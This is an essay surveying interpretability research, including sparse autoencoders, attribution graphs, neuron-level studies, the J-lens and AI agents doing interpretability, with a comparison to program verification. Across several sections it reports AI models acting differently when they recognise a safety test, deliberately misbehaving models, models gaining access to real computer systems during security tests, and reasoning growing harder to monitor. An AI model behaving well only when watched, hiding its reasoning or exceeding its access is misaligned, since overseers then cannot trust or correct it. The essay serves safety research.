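### How a sparse autoencoder works

Both teams started with a behaviour and looked for the parts of the model responsible for it. A sparse autoencoder is meant to list everything a layer of the model represents, without researchers first choosing a behaviour to explain.

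Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to list, but in 2023 most neurons each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 together mean "chair".

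A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these combinations. Call the model's activity at one point x, which is a list of numbers. The autoencoder computes

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where f says how active each feature is and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (the sum of all the numbers in f).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x and the second penalises using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

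Suppose the activity is two numbers, (1.3, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity exactly as 1.3A + 1.6B. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29. It can also use 2.06C, which gives about (1.24, 1.65). This is off by a distance of 0.08, but the loss is only 0.08² + 0.1 × 2.06, or about 0.21. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours using C alone. This explanation is right if the model was using C, in which case the small remainder is noise, but it is simple and false if the model was using A and B.

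So better engineering could not simply remove the errors. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that if an autoencoder with enough features didn't have to be sparse, it could copy its input almost exactly but would explain nothing.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the first widely noticed result in October 2023, on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They mostly studied an autoencoder with 4,096 features, and their largest had about 131,000. Many features were easy to recognise, such as one for Arabic script. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with the 4,096-feature autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model kept 79% of the improvement the neurons had made to its predictions.

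In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a frontier model. It had 256 times as many features as an earlier Anthropic autoencoder from about seven months before. Some features also controlled the model's behaviour. When the team amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

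However, about 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a large sample of text, which leaves about 12 million. Those did not cover everything the model could recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

A month later OpenAI announced an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4 ran on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its internal activity, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation.

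*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that the best autoencoders typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. That estimate is for one autoencoder in one layer, but studying a circuit requires them in several. Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field had missed this because papers reported the loss on a linear scale. Leo Gao broadly agreed, and added that the usual percentage compares the autoencoder with deleting the layer's activity altogether, which makes the result look better than it is. Bricken's 79% is a percentage of this kind.

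A model loses some of its performance when its activity passes through an autoencoder, and that loss may matter a great deal. A frontier model presumably gets many of its newest abilities from the last tenfold increase in computation, and those are the abilities people most want explained.

### Attribution graphs, step by step

A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how features lead to an answer on one prompt, and applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time. One prompt was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

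1. The researchers trained 30 million features to imitate what the model's blocks of neurons compute. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity at one point, whereas these features read the activity before a block and predict what that block and later ones will add to it.
2. They ran the model on the prompt and recorded which features were active. The features never reproduced the model exactly, so the researchers added an error term at each point for whatever was missing. They also fixed where each attention head was looking.
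3. With attention fixed, each feature affects later features by simple addition. The researchers could therefore calculate how much every feature contributed to every later one, and to the answer.
4. They deleted everything that contributed little, which still left a large graph.
5. A person went through the remaining features, grouped those with related meanings and gave each group a name. In this case, a "Dallas" group activated a "Texas" group, which combined with a "capital" group to produce "Austin".
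6. They tested this by changing the original model. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones taken from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

Step 6 makes the result convincing, because a graph someone had only imagined would be unlikely to predict the effect. The graph doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did, because step 2 fixes the attention patterns in advance.

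The researchers got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each attempt took a few hours of human work, even when the prompt was only tens of words long. At three hours per attempt, each success would take twelve hours. Explaining a thousand short prompts, far fewer than a model in use answers every minute, would take about seven person-years. That is more than the seL4 team expected to need for a second verified kernel.

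Even a satisfying account is incomplete. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* simplified two graphs about capital cities, much like the Dallas one, and measured the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passed through named features instead of error terms. The average share was 0.53. Questions about capitals are among researchers' favourite examples, so the figure for an ordinary request is probably lower.

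### Why two large teams changed course

By then Google DeepMind's interpretability team had lost confidence in sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them, mostly by reducing reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Nanda and colleagues later called this a tactical mistake, because nobody could say how low the error needed to be or what reducing it would make possible.

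The team learned more from trying to use the features, for example to detect harmful requests. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The researchers expected a probe using a few understandable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of request better than one using the raw activity, but it mostly did worse. They also got poor results when they tried to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Autoencoders remained useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, and Anthropic was still developing new kinds in June 2026, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2026).

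In September 2025 Rob Wiblin introduced an interview with Neel Nanda, who led the Google DeepMind team, by saying that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. The team's published position that December was a little softer. Nanda and colleagues could not rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with enough time, but they thought partial understanding was already useful and that researchers should choose tasks where success or failure is clear.

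Their main example came from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had repaired the safety test without a circuit or a list of features for the whole model.

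Richard Ngo objected to this approach in a long comment on the post. He argued that people who demand a plan for impact in advance tend to miss the most important breakthroughs, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have supplied one. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps. Neither side had much evidence from interpretability itself. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports the case for small steps, but researchers probably couldn't have produced it without years of curiosity-driven work on how networks represent concepts.

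Anthropic's interpretability team followed in December 2026. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. Developers had relied on reading that reasoning, so they need a replacement. Lindsey also wants to know how training will shape a model's behaviour in new situations, which an attribution graph for a single prompt can't show.

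### The case that networks are already readable

Other researchers still want to understand whole networks, and some now think it will be easier than the field assumed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped find. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in the essay while OpenAI was discussing buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

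The early evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary design improvements, but without making it larger or using new data, and now finds 99% to 100% of that layer easy to interpret. He thinks most of the apparent confusion in other networks comes from neurons that developed in stages during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these uses were unrelated.

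In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

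These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says himself. With a loose enough idea of what is related, almost any neuron looks tidy. Predictions are a better test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents study neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write a short description of each. A second model then used the description to

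- tell passages on which the neuron is active from random text, with 95% accuracy
- simulate the neuron's strong activity word by word, which recovered 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a proportion of what could be recovered
- write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word-pieces.

The third result is impressive, because a vague or mistaken description would not help anyone beat such a large collection. The first is easier than it sounds. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on one passage in a hundred, and predictions based on its description are wrong for 5% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. In 1,000 ordinary passages, those predictions would correctly flag nine or ten and wrongly flag about 50, so about five in six flagged passages would be false alarms.

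Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested raised its prediction error, or loss, by 2.9%. Bushnaq's complaint about linear scales applies here too. If the model's loss was about 2.0, then under the scaling law DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla, a 2.9% rise would be equivalent to training with roughly a third of the computation. The exact figure depends on the model and the text, but the weak activations evidently contribute to the model's predictions.

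inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this measurement on 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word-piece fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore look tidier as a percentage, but an explanation of what they do at each word has to mention many more neurons.

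*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers a different kind of support by looking at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds "John" on questions about password cracking and about the Gospels, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated jobs. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

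These findings make neurons look like much better units of analysis than people thought in 2023. They don't explain how millions of neurons work together, and the 73% applies to one neuron at a time. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2% to 4% that nobody understands amount to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the large laboratories knows whether the findings apply to those laboratories' private designs.

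Two further attempts at thorough understanding, OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers and compact proofs, have so far worked only on much smaller models.

### Reading what a model doesn't write

Researchers can use a simpler method to read a current model's activity as a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and demonstrate it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

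A language model keeps a long list of numbers at each position in the text, and each layer updates the list. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table to get a score for every word-piece it could write next. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to the list at earlier layers. Different layers use the numbers in different ways, so the results from early layers are often gibberish.

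The J-lens first translates the earlier numbers into the form that the last layer uses. To build the translation for a layer, the researchers measure how much a small change to each number there changes each number in the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h_layer

where h is the list of numbers at each layer. To read the activity at some point, they multiply it by J, apply the model's own table of scores and look at the words with the highest scores. Averaging matters because the aim is to find words the model is generally ready to say, whether or not it will say them in this case.

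Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model had recognised that it was being tested.

The researchers checked these readings in several ways. When they removed the words about tests from the model's activity, the model showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown otherwise. They also examined models deliberately trained to misbehave, so they knew what the lens ought to reveal. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". When they suppressed everything the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, which suggests that the words contribute to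 the reasoning.

The lens covers only a small part of the model by design. It cannot read most of the model's features, its output for about the first third of the layers is mostly noise, and it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word-piece. Its main limit, as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out, is that it identifies variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

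*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an outside test, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small models from 2019. The J-lens did worse in all 11 layers tested in one model and in 22 of 23 in the other. It may work better on large modern models, where Gurnee and colleagues tested it, but this result weakens their explanation of why it works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved the lens, mainly by excluding the kinds of position that add noise to the average.

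*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for describing a model's activations in whole sentences instead of single words. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description that leaves out something important will lead to a bad reconstruction, but the training doesn't require each sentence to be true, so a description can include plausible inventions. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model took a situation to be a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.

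### Monitors and investigations

Some of these tools now run routinely. Probes take so little compute that they can run on every request, and Google DeepMind uses them in Gemini to detect misuse. It found that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, so even this simple method needed work before it was reliable. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, running the J-lens as a monitor would also take almost no compute if it looked for only a small set of words.

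Companies also use interpretability to monitor training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a tool that finds training records in which chosen features are unusually active. In one record, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying some files because it could not delete them.

Neurons can also serve as detectors without any training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. A company that only wants to catch harmful requests therefore has little reason to pay for an understanding of how the model works. That understanding is more valuable when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

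In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Lindsey says investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the team has put a lot of work into them. Such conclusions about a model are harder to check in a real incident than in tests on deliberately corrupted models, because nobody knows the right answer. Investigators can rerun the situation with some of the model's internal activity removed and check whether several methods agree.

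### Size reached against share explained

| Year | What researchers examined | Parameters | How much they explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | One kind of sentence in GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 87% of the preference for the right name |
| 2023 | Choosing an answer's letter in Chinchilla | 70 billion | Part of how the heads find the letter |
| 2024 | One layer of GPT-4 | not published | Enough to match a model trained with a tenth of the computation |
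| 2025 | Single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku | not published | A satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts |
| 2026 | Single neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 73% of the recoverable damage, for strong activity |
| 2026 | Unspoken words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not published | No overall figure |

The largest models studied with mechanistic interpretability grew at least 8,000-fold in four years, from GPT-2 Small to the trillion-parameter models in Cammarata's essay, doubling in size every three to four months. No program analysis tool sustained that rate of improvement for a decade. But nine of the thirteen doublings came in the first eight months, when researchers first tried existing techniques on a large model. Companies now apply these methods to their newest models before release, so size is almost no longer an obstacle.

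The last column shows no trend because each row measures something different. The measure Bushnaq and Gao favoured comes closest to a common one. It replaces parts of a model with explanations of them and estimates how much training the degraded model appears to have had. If researchers had reported that figure for each new method since 2022, we could say how fast the share explained is rising.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

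A person would need about 930 working years to spend an hour on each of Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons, so machines have to write descriptions on that scale. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but most of the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity badly. GPT-4 worked from examples of text on which a neuron was active and guessed what they had in common. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used could run experiments to test their guesses and correct them.

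Agents can also investigate a whole model. In July 2025 Anthropic tested one on a model in which researchers had planted a hidden flaw. The agent found the root cause in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better on this kind of test when they could read descriptions of the model's activity. They also found that agents could sometimes succeed without seeing the data used to plant the flaw.

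These success rates are for flaws that researchers designed and could describe in a sentence or two. A flaw that arises in ordinary training may have no short description, and an agent that reports finding nothing may have missed a flaw.

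## Where the comparison between programs and neural networks holds

A researcher can inspect a neural network as well as a programmer with a debugger can inspect a program. The researcher knows all of the network's arithmetic and can read or change any number in it. Neel Nanda, in his interview with Wiblin, contrasted this with neuroscience, where nobody can rerun a brain under the same conditions with one neuron changed. To find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, researchers can use a method called activation patching. They ask the model which sport Jordan played and which sport Babe Ruth played, then repeat the question about Ruth while replacing the activity in one part of the model with what that part produced for Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part probably carries the fact.

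Good access to a neural network's internals may not be enough to understand it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubted that interpretability would ever become highly reliable. A commenter with experience in neuroscience mostly agreed, and wrote that many people in interpretability seem to assume that easy access and easy experiments would have solved neuroscience, but that its basic problems would remain. Programmers also had full access to their programs in 1949, decades before anyone verified a kernel. They still needed abstractions, separable parts, better search, tools that were allowed to miss some faults and, most recently, cheap labour whose work could be reliably checked.

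### Abstractions

Researchers have found useful abstractions for networks, but the interpretable ones lack the soundness guarantee that abstraction gave for programs. If Astrée's interval for a variable is too wide, the worst result is a false alarm, because the interval still contains every value the variable can take. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity as a few features and leaves a remainder that could contain anything, including what the researchers were looking for. Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that this remainder was going away. Intervals are sound for networks too, but they only bound the output and don't explain it.

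Superposition is one reason a clean description is hard to find. Suppose a model uses two neurons to represent three features, with the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The next layer computes how active a feature is by multiplying the activity by the feature's direction, number by number, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. If only A is active, the activity is (1, 0), and the readings are correct: 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both active, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are each about 0.5, half the true value. If all three are active, the activity is (0, 0), the same as when none are active.

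This arrangement works well enough if the features are rarely active together. But researchers' readings are only usually right, and changing one neuron changes several features at once. Unions in C similarly let different variables share the same memory. The seL4 programmers didn't use unions, but developers can only train a network to share less, which can be expensive, as the sparse models showed.

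Researchers disagree about how much superposition large models contain. Recent work by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues suggests that single neurons are much easier to interpret than most people thought in 2023. However, Nanda and colleagues were especially concerned about superposition in which a feature is spread over several layers. Describing one neuron at a time could miss such features.

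### Separable parts

The comparison is much weaker when it comes to analysing a system one part at a time. Infer could analyse procedures separately because programmers had already divided the code into procedures. Language models are "grown, not built", as Astral Codex Ten puts it, and training isn't designed to produce parts that someone could analyse separately.

In a transformer, every part reads from the same running list of numbers and adds to it, so any part may depend on any earlier one. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so there are 9,504 pairs of heads in which the earlier one could affect the later one. In a program, procedures that use different memory can't affect each other, and separation logic let Infer use this fact to ignore most of what surrounds a call. Researchers have no similar rule for telling which attention heads can't affect each other.

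Parts of a model can also take over each other's functions, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 Small. Nanda and colleagues list this self-repair among the main obstacles to reverse-engineering. Even when researchers can explain one part, the explanation may not hold after further training. Infer had to reanalyse only the procedures that changed and sometimes their callers, but that training can change every weight slightly, and nobody knows in advance which explanations will still be correct.

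Agents add a further difficulty because their behaviour develops over many steps, in which they pick words partly at random, call tools and read the results. An explanation of how the model chose one word covers only a very small part of that behaviour.

However, some evidence suggests that networks can be separated into parts. Weight-sparse models have small circuits, and some ordinary designs concentrate a circuit in one or two components. How separable a network is therefore depends partly on how people design and train it, but today's frontier models are not designed to be separable.

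### Search

Researchers often look for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, because smaller circuits are usually easier to understand. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this is for multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of every transformer. One of their problems is to find a set of neurons, within a given size limit, that by itself produces the same output as the full network on a given input.

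This problem is NP-complete, like SAT, so probably no method solves every case quickly. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, computer scientists believe the problem is even harder. It remains hard for shallow networks. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, a fast method also can't guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

An easier problem is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it needs. If we remove the neurons one at a time in a fixed order, the network works at the start and doesn't at the end, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. A binary search can find such a point by testing the middle of the list, then the middle of a half that must contain a break, and so on. For a million neurons this takes about 20 tests. The neurons left just before the break form a working circuit, but most of them may be useless.

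Popular methods for finding circuits remove one part at a time and put it back if the output changes too much. They can keep unnecessary parts when those parts cancel each other out. Suppose three parts contribute y, x and −x to the output. Removing x or −x alone changes the output, so the search keeps all three, although y alone would be enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a similar example with logic gates. The paper's most thorough method also tries removing up to three parts together, which gets closer to the smallest circuit but takes much longer.

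These hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't show that circuit search will fail on real models. SAT is also hard in the worst case, yet SAT solvers are useful in practice. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the one-input problem can be translated into SAT, so researchers could use SAT solvers on it. They also write that intractability "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. In addition, a useful explanation doesn't always need the smallest circuit.

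The results are still a reason to distrust a fast method that claims to find minimal circuits in general. They also help explain why circuits that match a model on test examples often fail on other inputs, since finding a circuit that matches on every input is a harder problem than the one these methods solve. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easy, as formulas from engineering problems seem to, but Adolfi and colleagues thought the evidence so far was against this.

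Finding neurons that are active on every example of one kind and on none of another is easy, because a program can check each neuron separately. That may help explain why researchers described single neurons in large models much sooner than complete circuits. Circuit search is also starting to require less computation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares a new method, CircuitLasso, with a leading intervention-based method, and finds that which one needs less computation depends on how many places in the model researchers want to examine. Better search will probably help interpretability as it helped program analysis, but mostly with questions about particular examples.

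### Labour without a reliable checker

AI agents can already propose explanations in huge numbers. The xv6 project could use cheap labour because Rocq rejected every invalid proof, but interpretability has no equivalent check. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested how well common criteria can tell explanations apart. It used a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every circuit in it.

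They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, which makes roughly 45,500 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways to compute XOR:

- "A or B, but not both"
- "A without B, or B without A".

Researchers looked for places in the network whose activity matched the steps of either method, including when they changed that activity. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each method.

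Larger networks made this worse. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These were all toy networks, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can also get different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis.

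People want to use an explanation of a network to predict what it will do in new situations. Having many explanations can then be a problem, because two that agree on every test may disagree about those situations. A theorem can also have many proofs, but there any valid one will do.

Nanda told Wiblin about a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome. The edit could have produced this result by replacing the old fact or by adding a much stronger signal that drowned it out. Later tests supported the second explanation, because the edited model would also name Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace after the sentence "I love the Eiffel Tower".

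An imperfect test is a particular problem when agents can produce many explanations with little human effort. Suppose agents propose 1,000 explanations, of which only 10 are right, and a test accepts all the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. About 50 of the 60 it accepts are wrong.

Researchers can build real checkers for small networks. Hadad and colleagues join a network and a proposed circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a small region, such as all slight variations of an image. They compared circuits found by testing samples with circuits whose search used these proofs:

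| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average time per sampled circuit | Average time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

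At least in these networks, most circuits that pass ordinary tests can fail after tiny changes to the input. All the proved circuits still matched the network after such changes, and they were only slightly larger. But the proofs depend on verifiers that can't yet handle frontier models. They also show only that a circuit behaves like the network, so someone could still misinterpret what its parts mean.

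Researchers can test an explanation of a large model by checking whether it helps them do a task. Nanda and colleagues recommend "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. They warn that a method can succeed at the proxy but fail at the real task. A lie detector that recognises only thoughts like "I should lie now" would do well on an easy benchmark but miss a model that deceives more subtly.

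AI agents do very well on problems where a benchmark can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had not used. However, the agents worked on training rather than interpretability, and the researchers chose problems that public benchmarks could measure. The paper cites a warning that an automated researcher's errors can go undetected when fallible humans check its work. Interpretability researchers can therefore use agents as cheap labour, but agents will help most on questions where researchers can build a good test.

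### Accepting missed faults

The comparison holds best for incomplete tools. Infer was valuable although it missed bugs, and a tool that detects some of a model's misbehaviour is valuable too. Researchers repaired a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using only a single direction in the model's activity. They got this direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and they understood very little of the rest of the model.

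The comparison has three weak points. Bug-finding tools look for things that are wrong in almost any program, such as reading freed memory, so one rule can work for thousands of programs. Deception has no comparable rule, and the internal activity that accompanies it may be harmless when a model is writing a novel. A programmer can also confirm a bug by finding an input that triggers it, but an interpretability result that suggests bad intentions is harder to confirm. Finally, a capable model might try to avoid detection, which ordinary bugs don't do.

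Nanda accepts that interpretability can miss faults. His 2025 post responded to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Nanda once believed that only interpretability could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards, since a deceptive model can fake its writing much more easily than its internal activity. He now thinks interpretability can't meet that standard any more than other methods can, because researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. He therefore wants interpretability to be one safeguard among several, alongside reading a model's written reasoning and testing it with traps.

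Combining safeguards helps more when they miss different cases. If three safeguards each catch 80% of cases and fail independently, only 0.8% of cases get past all three. If they all miss the same cases, 20% get through. Interpretability may be useful even when it is no more accurate than other methods, because it uses a different source of evidence.

One reader objected in the comments that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception in the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it described. Someone else argued that a complete account may not be needed, because it could be enough to know whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. That goal seems easier to reach, but it still requires a measure of deception that stays reliable as models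 change.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises this approach on different grounds, arguing that teams give understanding less priority once they judge their work by whether it improves a metric, and that tools which describe a model's activity in words may report thoughts the model didn't have. The first point resembles Richard Ngo's objection, and there is still little evidence either way.

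Nanda's pessimism is mainly about research by people. He says he can't reason well about what would happen if huge numbers of advanced AI systems did interpretability research, and that they might make breakthroughs he can't foresee.

### Whether mechanisms are the wrong level

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers, think interpretability researchers are studying models at the wrong level and should begin with patterns across many neurons. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the same reasoning applies to neural networks, which are also complex systems, with vast numbers of weak connections. They also argue that if a paragraph could explain a model that takes up terabytes, the model itself could probably have been far smaller.

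They also point to interpretability's poor record. In 2020 researchers tested a popular method that highlights the parts of an image on which a classifier supposedly relies. Its pictures barely changed when they replaced layers of the network with random numbers, so the pictures can't have shown what the network had learned. In 2021 other researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text.

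The argument about size is a convincing reason to doubt that we can find a short explanation of everything a model does, but a much weaker reason to doubt that we can find short answers to particular questions, like the result Astrée produced on runtime errors in the A380's software.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger objection is that simplified explanations leave out the edge cases where simple rules fail, and those cases are often the dangerous ones. Features and circuits are open to this objection because, unlike Astrée's intervals, they simplify by leaving things out.

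Their alternative, representation engineering, finds patterns of activity that correspond to something like honesty and strengthens or weakens them. Recent work partly supports this approach. The direction that repaired the Sonnet 4.5 test was a pattern of this kind, and Lindsey says that Anthropic's team now studies models at several levels of abstraction. But a high-level method can hide whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. Hendrycks and Hiscott list making models unlearn dangerous knowledge among representation engineering's successes, while Nanda told Wiblin that unlearning methods mostly suppress knowledge, which someone with full control of the model can easily recover. To tell the difference, researchers have to look at the mechanism or try hard to bring the knowledge back.

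### Exact answers about a limited domain

Other researchers accept that nobody will explain a whole frontier model, but still want more than evidence from samples. They compare the task to debugging. A programmer who fixes a crash finds the code responsible, changes it and checks that nothing else broke, without understanding the whole program. Similarly, a researcher would find the mechanism behind a network's behaviour, change it, and prove that the behaviour cannot occur for any input in a stated domain. It wouldn't matter if several explanations fitted, as long as the proof covered every way the network could produce the behaviour within that domain.

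This proposal avoids some of the main problems because it needs a specification for only one behaviour and has a real checker. Hadad and colleagues show that parts of it are possible, but their networks are small and their domains are tiny regions around particular images.

It is much harder to state a useful domain for language. A verifier can't use "all requests for help with a cyberattack" as a set of inputs, and a list of a thousand such requests would leave out new ones. Developers could get round this by building a system that recognises inputs outside the proved domain and refuses them, as Linux refuses eBPF programs that its verifier can't check. But people use frontier models because the models can handle requests that nobody anticipated, so a model that refused everything outside a small domain would lose much of its value.

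## Turning the record into a forecast

People have been forecasting the future of program verification since the 1970s, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to score. Their mistakes show where a forecast about interpretability is likely to go wrong.

### Proofs that nobody would read

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the most famous forecast about program verification, that it was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Proofs about programs, they thought, are too long and dull for anyone to do this, and a proof without readers is worthless. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought a real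 program would never even get that message, because every real program contains mistakes.

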